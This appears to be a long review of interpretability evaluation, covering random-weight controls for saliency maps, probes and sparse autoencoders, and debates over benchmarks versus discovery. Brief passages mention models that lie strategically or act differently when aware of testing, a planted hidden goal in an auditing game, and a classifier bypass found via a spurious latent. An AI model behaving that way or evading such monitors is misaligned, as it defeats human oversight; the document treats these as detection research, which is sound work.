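The best-known test of this kind comes from work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps. They replaced the classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map at each step. A classifier with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explained the original classifier's decisions should change.

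When the classifier's upper layers were randomized, maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. That method behaved much like an edge detector. People had probably trusted these maps by eye because the outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation for the answer "bird". A second test trained the classifier on shuffled labels and compared the maps again.

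Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied the idea to probes by randomising the labels. In their main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "bank" might always be a 7. Nothing about the language explains these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which. The paper defines

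selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, and a simpler one gets 96% and 70%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second 26. The simpler probe's result is much better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. They also found that probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but those on the second were much more selective. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure used.

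Researchers have since limited how complex a probe may be, and have also tried removing a concept from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. But the broader problem remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, lists plausible-looking results that saliency maps, probes, SAEs, searches for circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task) and methods that intervene on a network's internals have produced on random networks. Circuit researchers also use random controls, and one pre-registered study compared its circuits with random ones of the same size.

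### Training SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) brought the weight-randomisation test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models, using models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The five conditions they tested for each model included the ordinary trained model and the same model with its real weights from before training began. In two others, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

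The fifth condition was meant to make the method fail. The model kept its trained weights, but each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The study ran automated interpretability on 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. A language model was given texts with certain tokens marked and had to decide whether the marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the AUROC on this test was about the same for the trained network and the three random ones at every layer tested, while the fifth condition stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. Loss recovered, one of the usual measures, is not meaningful for the random networks because they predict the next word very poorly with or without an SAE.

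The failure of the fifth condition shows that the scores can fall when the input has no consistent structure. The random networks kept that structure because each token always entered them as the same vector. A latent that fires only on the word "kindness" is easy to describe, its activations are easy to predict, and it can exist in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already consist of many sparse elements that a random network mostly preserves, or that the random network may itself make its activations sparser. They leave open which explanation is right.

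One measure, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, tended to separate the trained network from the random ones. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its activation equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in that way. The SAEs were therefore finding different things in trained and random networks, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference.

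This result has limits. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found clear separation in one-layer models. In transformers that process chess games, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from a trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues think language may be unusual because rare words tend to have specific meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. According to a comment under the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Marks and others considered the Pythia results valid but partly a product of how the automated descriptions work.

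### The synthetic test

Running an SAE on a random network shows what it finds when there is nothing learned to find. Artificial data can test whether an SAE finds directions known to be in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, an angle of less than about 37 degrees.

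In the easier setting, every direction was equally likely to be active. In the harder one, the most common direction appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million, which is closer to how latents behave in real SAEs. Three of the four designs did badly in the harder setting, recovering 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. These were BatchTopK (which picks the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones). BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. In the easier setting, each of these two recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

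TopK, the older design that keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43% of true features in the harder setting and 99.9% in the easier one. The February abstract reported that SAEs recover only 9%, but the revised version limits that claim to three of the four designs.

The test is harder than it looks. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, positive or negative. With 20 concepts active at strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive concept's direction typically add up to about 0.45, positive or negative. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive concepts would then have a larger dot product than the 1 expected of an active concept, so even an encoder that knew the true directions would often pick the wrong latents. The same calculation for a real SAE in this study, with 160 active latents among 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, gives about five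 inactive latents above that threshold. The artificial data match real SAEs in the total number of latents per dimension, but have more active latents per dimension.

Crowding can't fully explain the three designs' poor results, though, because TopK had the same data and recovered nearly everything in the easier setting. Its result also weakens one of the paper's explanations, that the problem comes from training SAEs to minimise reconstruction error, since TopK is trained to do that too.

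Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger artificial benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, JumpReLU 84%, BatchTopK 80% and Matryoshka 77%. The average similarity between the true directions and the closest learned ones was 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31, respectively. Explained variance ranked the designs correctly, but BatchTopK's 80% was a very misleading guide to how well it had recovered the true directions.

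### The frozen controls

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built controls by freezing or constraining part of an SAE during training. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire. A soft-frozen decoder can turn each direction during training, but the direction's cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and only its thresholds and the decoder learn.

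The SAEs and controls were trained on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. In the main comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. The controls scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

In causal editing, the researcher takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France", replaces some latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

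These headline figures come from two controls, 0.69 from the frozen decoder and 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents at that layer, including a follow-up in which the decoder could turn less. The cosine limits of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to angles of about 37, 26 and 18 degrees.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
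|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder may turn up to 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder may turn up to 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder may turn up to 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder frozen, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Decoder frozen, directions drawn to fit real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

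An edit that changes nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, the average of about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for leaving the others alone. One control on Llama failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, and it still scored 0.485 on editing. So a frozen decoder that scores 0.55 hardly edits anything, while the trained SAE, at 0.72, does edit facts. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scores only 0.51 and the controls 0.49 to 0.51, so that comparison can show almost no difference between them.

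Probing has a similar floor, since guessing scores 0.5. The better frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder keeps about 62%. With five latents instead of one, the trained SAE scores 0.849 and the best control 0.797. The paper calls this 6% relative gap modest, but the control makes about a third more mistakes.

Each result is an average over three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure to test whether the trained SAE was better than the random control. It was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. A comparison based on three runs can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the control are equal. The abstract's word "match" is too strong for probing and editing, where training helped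 significantly in about two-thirds of comparisons.

### How random the controls are

The main claim depends on the controls being unable to learn what an SAE should learn, but two of the three kinds of control can learn quite a lot of it.

A soft-frozen direction can end up 37 degrees from where it started. At that angle, it is 0.8 times the original direction plus 0.6 times a new perpendicular one, which can line up with a concept the model uses. Without any training, the best overlap between a given concept and 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.1. Training can raise that overlap to about 0.6, so a soft-frozen baseline can learn a lot even though it counts as random.

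The paper argues the reverse. It calculates that the chance of a given concept lying within 37 degrees of any of the random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and concludes that the soft-frozen decoder can't align closely with the concept. That's correct if alignment means cosine similarity above 0.8, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 can still respond to the concept and change it.

The table supports this reading. A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions explains 43% of the variance, and letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees raises that to 69%. The same change raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. If directions near their random starting points were good enough by themselves, allowing such a small turn should not help so much.

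Korznikov and colleagues included this control because an SAE's explained variance had nearly levelled off after 5% of the training steps, at 0.80 against a final 0.86, when most of its directions had barely moved. They suspected that SAEs reconstruct well by making tiny adjustments to random directions. But directions may keep improving after reconstruction has levelled off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which studies a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the SAE's reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 2.44 times the level expected of random dictionaries. Agreement between separate runs doesn't prove that either found the model's own concepts, but directions that had stayed near separate random starting points would not agree.

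The frozen-decoder control leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines when latents fire. Probing and automated interpretability both depend on when latents fire, so this control doesn't randomise the part they test. The better-scoring version also draws its "random" directions from the spread of the model's real activations, which gives it some information about the model. It scored 0.692 on probing, against 0.669 with uniformly random directions.

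The frozen encoder is the cleanest control for these two measures because training cannot change what each latent responds to. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE, which averaged 0.90 on an interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Random encoders still produced some latents with sensible descriptions, such as names of sports teams. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match a recognisable topic by chance, which is a good reason not to judge an SAE by its most interpretable examples.

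### Whether the fault lies in SAEs or the measures

The February version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract concludes instead that current measures are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The revised conclusion fits the evidence better. On real models, the controls show that a high score is easy to get, which leaves open how good the trained SAE is. The synthetic test is direct evidence against SAEs, but only against particular designs under particular conditions.

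TopK recovered far more true directions than the other designs in artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen controls remained competitive, as theirs did. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple artificial setting. It could equally mean that TopK really is better on Gemma and the measures can't detect it. Nobody can tell which from these scores, including a team using them to choose between designs.

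A weak measure can also make an SAE look impressive even when a method that doesn't interpret the activations scores about as well. K-means sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average, without representing it as a sum of concepts. In an informal weekend experiment, a researcher found that K-means explained 72–87% of the variance in a language model's activations, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. The first version of the comparison mistakenly used different formulas for the two methods, because SAEBench computes a ratio for each activation and averages the ratios instead of dividing the totals. The researcher concluded that the corrected numbers were not evidence for or against SAEs. They do show that a method can explain 80% of the variance without finding any concepts.

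The paper recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen controls on the same data, score everything on the same measures, repeat the runs if possible, and interpret the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single verdict. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the three controls add roughly a day and a half of computing. Most laboratories can manage that, but the protocol doesn't specify how large a gap ought to be.

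### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many locations in the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the answer better than chance.

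Correcting for the number of tests should remove the first result, but it won't catch the harder cases, where a finding looks large compared with chance and small compared with a random network.

The paper proposes treating every explanation as an estimate, in the way a statistician treats a drug's effect. An explanation e is a simplified model that should answer questions q about the network. Its expected error is

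L(e) = E[D(q(network), e(q))]

where q(network) is the true answer, e(q) is the explanation's answer, D measures how far apart they are, and the average runs over the questions the researcher cares about. For a linear probe, the questions are which label goes with each activation, the allowed explanations are linear functions, and D counts mistakes. Writing this down forces a researcher to state which questions the explanation is for. It doesn't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour their method, but readers can see the choice.

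The estimate needs an uncertainty and an explicit baseline to beat. Completely random weights are one option. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained network can show how much of a finding was already present early in training. Shuffled labels serve much the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control task.

A team can turn any of these into a formal test by drawing B random versions and counting how many score at least as well as the real one:

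p = (1 + number of random versions that do as well) ÷ (B + 1)

If the imaginary team trained 20 random dictionaries and none reached 0.91, p would be 1/21, or about 0.048. That would be reasonable evidence that training the dictionary helped, but the gain over the random dictionary's usual score would still be only 0.05. The team needs both numbers because the p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain.

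Random controls don't solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. All of them might beat a random network. Researchers then have to run tests that can distinguish between the explanations, usually by intervening on the network, or report every explanation that fits.

The paper applies the same standard to people who judge methods by usefulness, since a benchmark without a random control or an uncertainty estimate can also produce false discoveries. The standard covers only claims that someone is ready to test, not exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses.

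## The case for judging methods by discovery and understanding

The imaginary team's dictionary beat its random control but lost to the raw-activation probe. Google DeepMind's team would use the probe to catch harmful prompts. Some researchers accept that but would keep working on the dictionary, because it might find concepts nobody thought to label and because people can read its parts. They also distrust the rule itself, because deep theories can take decades to become useful and a test task can stop reflecting the goal behind it.

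### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Training a linear probe requires a named concept and labelled examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their defence of SAEs on this requirement in *Position*. SAEs did worse than simple methods when the task was to detect a concept, steer a model towards it or make the model forget it, so the researchers chose the concept at the start. SAEs did well when the task was to find the concept, even a familiar one. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

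Their main example is Movva and colleagues' method for finding what in a text predicts a number attached to it, such as clicks on a headline. The researchers train an SAE on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts), pick the latents that best predict the clicks, and ask a language model to describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. Discovery methods can be compared with baselines too, and the researchers compared theirs with skipping the SAE, prompting a language model for ideas, and using older tools such as topic models and counts of short phrases. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful.

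An SAE can be good at suggesting hypotheses despite losing information, because researchers don't need it to test them. Once they suspect that protests matter, they can label every headline for protests and measure the effect directly. If the latent fires on 60 of 100 headlines about protests, a detector built on it would miss 40, but the new labels cover all 100. Researchers can also use these labels to find out if the hypothesis is wrong.

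Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a different kind of discovery when it used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The model's first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second ended in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, a unit for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and the team confirmed this by intervening on those units. Someone could have trained a probe for planned rhymes, but only after suspecting that the model planned them.

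Peng and colleagues distinguished known from unknown concepts after most of the results were in, so the distinction has to be tested on new results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, describes a study in which SAEs and ordinary language models each proposed ways that one model's answers differ from other models' answers to the same prompts. A judge then checked whether each difference was real, meaning a gap in frequency of more than 1%. The SAE's proposals were confirmed more often when the comparison covered many models, and about equally often otherwise. One possible reason is that the language-model methods summarise or cluster the answers first, which loses detail. The SAE did have an advantage, but a narrower one than the slogan about unknown concepts suggests, and the test can't reveal differences that both methods missed.

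Some researchers would agree with all of this and still prefer the probe test, because they think the most important problems involve known concepts. Someone who filters requests for help with biological weapons, for example, already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues reply that many important questions don't start with a known concept, such as which details of a job application sway a model that screens candidates.

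### Faults in a dataset

The best-known SAE discovery by Google DeepMind's team was a flaw in its own data. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues learned from SAE latents that only their harmless prompts contained questions. A classifier trained on those prompts could have learned to treat questions as safe, and it would have scored well on similar prompts but missed harmful questions.

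*AudioSAE* (2026) describes a similar case from Anthropic's 2024 work on classifying prompts about biological weapons. The researchers found a latent for academic formatting that wrongly predicted harmlessness, and exploited it to get harmful prompts past the classifier.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could have found such faults. In one of their datasets, a single latent separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too was most active on punctuation.

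The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. The linear probe picked out the same kind of labeling mistake. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with about a quarter of the labels.

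On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the linear probe did. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels, and the SAE had not. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences, but it was still useful for finding labelling mistakes.

Researchers can find these faults by reading the examples on which a linear probe scores highest, which removes much of the case for training an SAE just to check a dataset. But this reply to the discovery argument relies on hindsight. In both of their cases, Kantamneni and colleagues found the fault with an SAE first and only then checked whether the probe could have revealed it. They add that a probe gives one coarse direction, whereas an SAE splits the signal into many parts, so an SAE might reveal a second or third fault that the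 largest one hides. Nobody in these studies measured how often that happens.

To test discovery fairly, someone outside the team could plant ten faults in a dataset and keep the list secret. One group of researchers would get SAE latents, another a linear probe with its highest-scoring examples, and a third only the texts and a language model. Before the test, the team would decide how many more faults than the other groups the SAE group must find for the SAE work to continue, and how many false alarms it may raise.

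The auditing game that Marks cited is the closest anyone seems to have come, because its designers planted a hidden goal and did not tell the teams what it was. But the data the teams received included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search. Google DeepMind's team doubted that this approach would work on a real case. The game also tested whether auditors could find the goal at all, and did not specify a result that would end work on any of their tools.

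### Less accuracy, more to read

A company that has to justify its decisions might prefer an SAE probe to a linear probe, even if the SAE probe misses a few more harmful prompts, because it can show a reviewer which latents set off each alarm. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, made this choice for a monitor of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a trading system.

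Tatsat and Shater tried to predict from a model's activations, just before each step, whether the step needed a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, passed them through existing SAEs at several layers, and trained probes on 200 to 2,000 selected latents. They used data from NVIDIA's collection of agent transcripts and also tested the probes, without retraining, on a separate tool-use benchmark. In an appendix, they trained the same probes on raw activations.

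| | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: accuracy | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Tool needed: macro-F1 | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.817 | 0.753 |
| Risk level: accuracy | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Risk level: macro-F1 | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.699 |
| New benchmark, tool needed: agreement | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
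| New benchmark, risk level: agreement | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. The raw-activation probes performed better on every measure on familiar held-out data and in three of the four comparisons on the new benchmark.

On Gemma, the SAE probe lost by a clear margin, making 1.5 times as many errors about whether a tool was needed and three times as many about risk. Its 88.5% accuracy on risk was only slightly better than the 86.7% that a monitor would have scored by always answering "low", since 870 of the 1,004 tool calls in its test set were low-risk. However, the SAE probe caught 61 of the 89 high-risk calls, all of which that monitor would have missed.

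Tatsat and Shater keep SAEs, without claiming they are the accurate choice, because an alarm comes with a list of latents and layers that a reviewer can inspect. They think this matters in finance, where people have to trace errors and escalate them. Some of the lists look helpful. For risk on Gemma, the top latents concern usernames, passwords and logging in. But the top latents for whether a tool is needed have labels such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "high-freq common words, punctuation", and it's hard to see what a reviewer would do with those.

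They tested whether the selected latents matter by setting them to zero and running the probe again. Removing the top 10 on GPT-OSS changed the answer in 4 of 10 steps, while removing the top 200 on Gemma changed it in 1 of 10. Ten steps per model is thin evidence, and as Tatsat and Shater point out, the test concerns the probe's answer, not the model's own decision to call a tool. They measured what was lost by making the probe readable, but did not test whether reviewers who see the latents diagnose failures better than reviewers who see only a raw probe's score and its highest-scoring examples.

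Kantamneni and colleagues give a rare example of how inspecting part of a probe can help. One of their probes had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Its best latent scored an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test sentences but 0.64 once they were translated into French. The researchers tested that latent on the phrase in 15 other languages and found that it favoured English and ignored French altogether. A dense probe has no single part they could have tested this way. But the latent's automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", so a reviewer who trusted it would have expected the latent to work in French.

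They also ran something close to the test that Marks had proposed, with a language model in place of a human reader. The model ranked eight latents by their descriptions, and the researchers kept only the most relevant. On two tasks this raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of what the probes had lost on unfamiliar data.

A stopping criterion based on this argument needs two thresholds, the largest loss of accuracy the team will accept and the smallest gain it requires for people who read the output. The team could measure that gain by comparing the share of false alarms whose cause reviewers correctly identify in ten minutes when they have the SAE's output and when they have the raw probe and its top examples. It could also use the raw probe to raise alarms and the SAE to help explain them. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the explanation would describe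 a different detector from the one that raised the alarm.

### Theories that take decades

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a researcher at Stanford, argues for patience with the whole field. He points out that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption needed it, and information theory irrelevant until digital communication did. For years, other researchers mocked neural networks as a dead end, and the AI industry now depends on them. Having watched several such reversals, Potts is reluctant to dismiss any area outright and prefers to debate individual claims.

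His replies to sceptics do that:

- To people who think that large networks are too complex to understand, he answers that engineers built them and can inspect everything inside, which biologists can't say of cells, and biologists haven't given up.
- Others say that AI is engineering and can do without theory. He compares this to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics.
- He rejects the complaint that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of network.
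- Some sceptics cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple systems with more computing power beat systems built on human insight. Potts answers that insight can help simple systems grow. Researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found a scheme that made today's very long inputs possible.

Potts's examples of improvements depend on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis of how networks behave. Interpretability surely helps under that definition, but that doesn't specifically support SAEs or any other method a team might be considering dropping.

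He concedes the most on safety, where he had no success story. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes by ordinary analysis and fixed them through training and the system prompt. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers subtracted the test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is arguably the kind of success he was looking for, and it came from a very simple method.

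His list of vindicated fields leaves out the obscure fields that stayed obscure. Without knowing how many of those there were, we can't tell whether patience with an obscure field is usually justified. Stopping work on one method in one laboratory also doesn't end a field.

But laboratories may not decide independently. In 2026, Potts described how the field rushed into SAEs on little evidence, then dropped them as abruptly when a few influential insiders turned negative. He compared dropping them to giving up carpentry on learning that jigsaws are good only for curves. He also thought Google DeepMind's team had given the full reverse-engineering of large models only about four years, when it might take forty or four hundred. If other laboratories copy each decision to stop, one team's sensible rule could end a line of research.

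Potts also supports benchmarks, however. He helped create AxBench in a few months and on a small budget, and SAEs lost to simple baselines at steering on it. He argues that a field without benchmarks follows fashion, and that a good score is often the only way for an outsider to get an idea considered. His patience also doesn't extend to SAEs in particular. He estimated that repeating the training of Gemma Scope would cost more than $200,000 in computing, which he thinks undermines the claim that SAEs are a tool for free exploration.

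A gate for a long-term theory can require predictions, though not a useful product. Researchers would write down what the theory implies about a model's behaviour in cases they haven't examined, ask colleagues without the theory to guess as well, and compare the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* already allows a milder version, in which researchers predict the effect of an intervention and check. Individual studies do this, as Lindsey's team did with the rhymes. A research programme could also set dates by which its predictions must beat the guesses, but none of the defences of patience discussed here includes such dates. Potts, for example, doesn't say what would make him give up, although he does say what would have convinced him about safety.

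### Tasks that stop tracking the goal

Even a good proxy task can mislead researchers who optimize for it hard enough. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Google DeepMind's team warns of this, giving the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score extremely well on a benchmark but miss any model that lies strategically.

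The Sonnet 4.5 result carries a similar risk. If the test-awareness direction also contained something connected to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

The team recommends that researchers regularly attack their own proxies. In June 2026, a reviewer who agreed with most of the team's approach objected that this advice doesn't specify when or how to do this, or who should do it. The omission matters because the people best placed to notice that a task is no longer a good proxy are often those whose method performs best on it.

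Another critic argued in 2026 that pragmatic interpretability combines the worst of two kinds of research. Researchers who study a model's internals need extra tools and computing, yet they compete on a safety score with people who ignore the internals. Work survives if it scores well enough, whether or not anyone learned something about the model. The critic cited a new tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its makers admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool might describe things that aren't there. The critic advised researchers to commit to either understanding the model or improving the score.

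Google DeepMind's approach requires a project that offers a new method to beat baselines, and a project that offers understanding to make correct predictions about something relevant to safety. So the critic is wrong that the approach applies a single standard, but may be right about what happens in practice, since a score is easier to publish and compare than an insight.

The drift argument also applies to the measures that discovery-minded researchers would use instead. The clearest case is the team's own pursuit of better reconstructions in 2024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the study of 113 datasets, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better, but across eight designs Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not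 statistically significant. An interpretability score has the same problem if it is about the same for a trained network and a random one.

So the possibility of drift is a good reason to limit how long each task is used, but a weak reason to abandon task-based tests. After a method passes, someone who did not develop it would choose a new task with the same goal, and the first pass would count only if the method also passed the new task without further tuning. Researchers have occasionally done this after the fact. Tsatsos did it for harmful-intent probes, which raised many false alarms on an independent set of prompts.

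## How strong the baseline has to be

The imaginary team's dictionary looked good against word counts and bad against a linear probe. After choosing the linear probe as the baseline, the team still has to decide how strong to make it. The probe can read one token or the whole prompt, and the team can try one setting or fifty. People naturally work harder on their own method than on the baseline. In several published comparisons, an SAE's lead shrank or disappeared once somebody put similar work into the baseline.

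### Probing under hard conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether SAEs help people train better probes. The tasks included telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one statement logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The prompts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The probes read the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

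On the SAE side were sparse probes with 16 or 128 latents, from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Against them were five ordinary methods on raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation
- nearest neighbours, which labels a prompt like the most similar training prompts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
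- a small neural network

The researchers tried ten settings for each of the five.

They didn't expect SAEs to win when there was plenty of clean data, because a dictionary loses some information. Their hope was that a few meaningful latents would help when the training data were too poor for a dense probe to find the right direction. So they made the data worse in four ways:

- For little data, they trained on 20 different sample sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024.
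- For unbalanced classes, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- For corrupted labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested on clean ones.
- For shifted data, they tested on prompts unlike the training prompts in eight of the tasks. In some they translated the prompts, and in others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters.

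SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. The researchers found the same result for the first three conditions on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

### Adding SAEs to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has the five ordinary methods would do better by adding SAE probes, rather than simply asking which probe had the higher test score. They called this design a quiver of arrows, with each method as an arrow.

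For each task, they trained every method in the toolkit and picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Then they recorded the test score of that one method. They did this once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added:

gain = test AUROC of the method picked from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method picked from baselines alone

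With plenty of clean data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average gain was slightly negative. A larger toolkit can do worse because validation scores depend partly on chance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. The user picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test data.

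Picking the better method after seeing the test scores would hide this loss. Adding another method can raise the highest score but never lower it, so even a useless method would seem to help. Suppose every probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and each test score has a random error of about 0.01. The highest of five scores is then about 0.912 on average. With six equally good SAE probes added, the highest of the eleven is about 0.916, so the SAE probes appear to add 0.004 purely by luck. If the choice is based on separate validation data, the expected test score is 0.90 with or without the SAE probes.

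Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the design is biased against SAEs, because including several SAE probes in the toolkit gives several chances for one of them to get a lucky validation score. They therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still lost.

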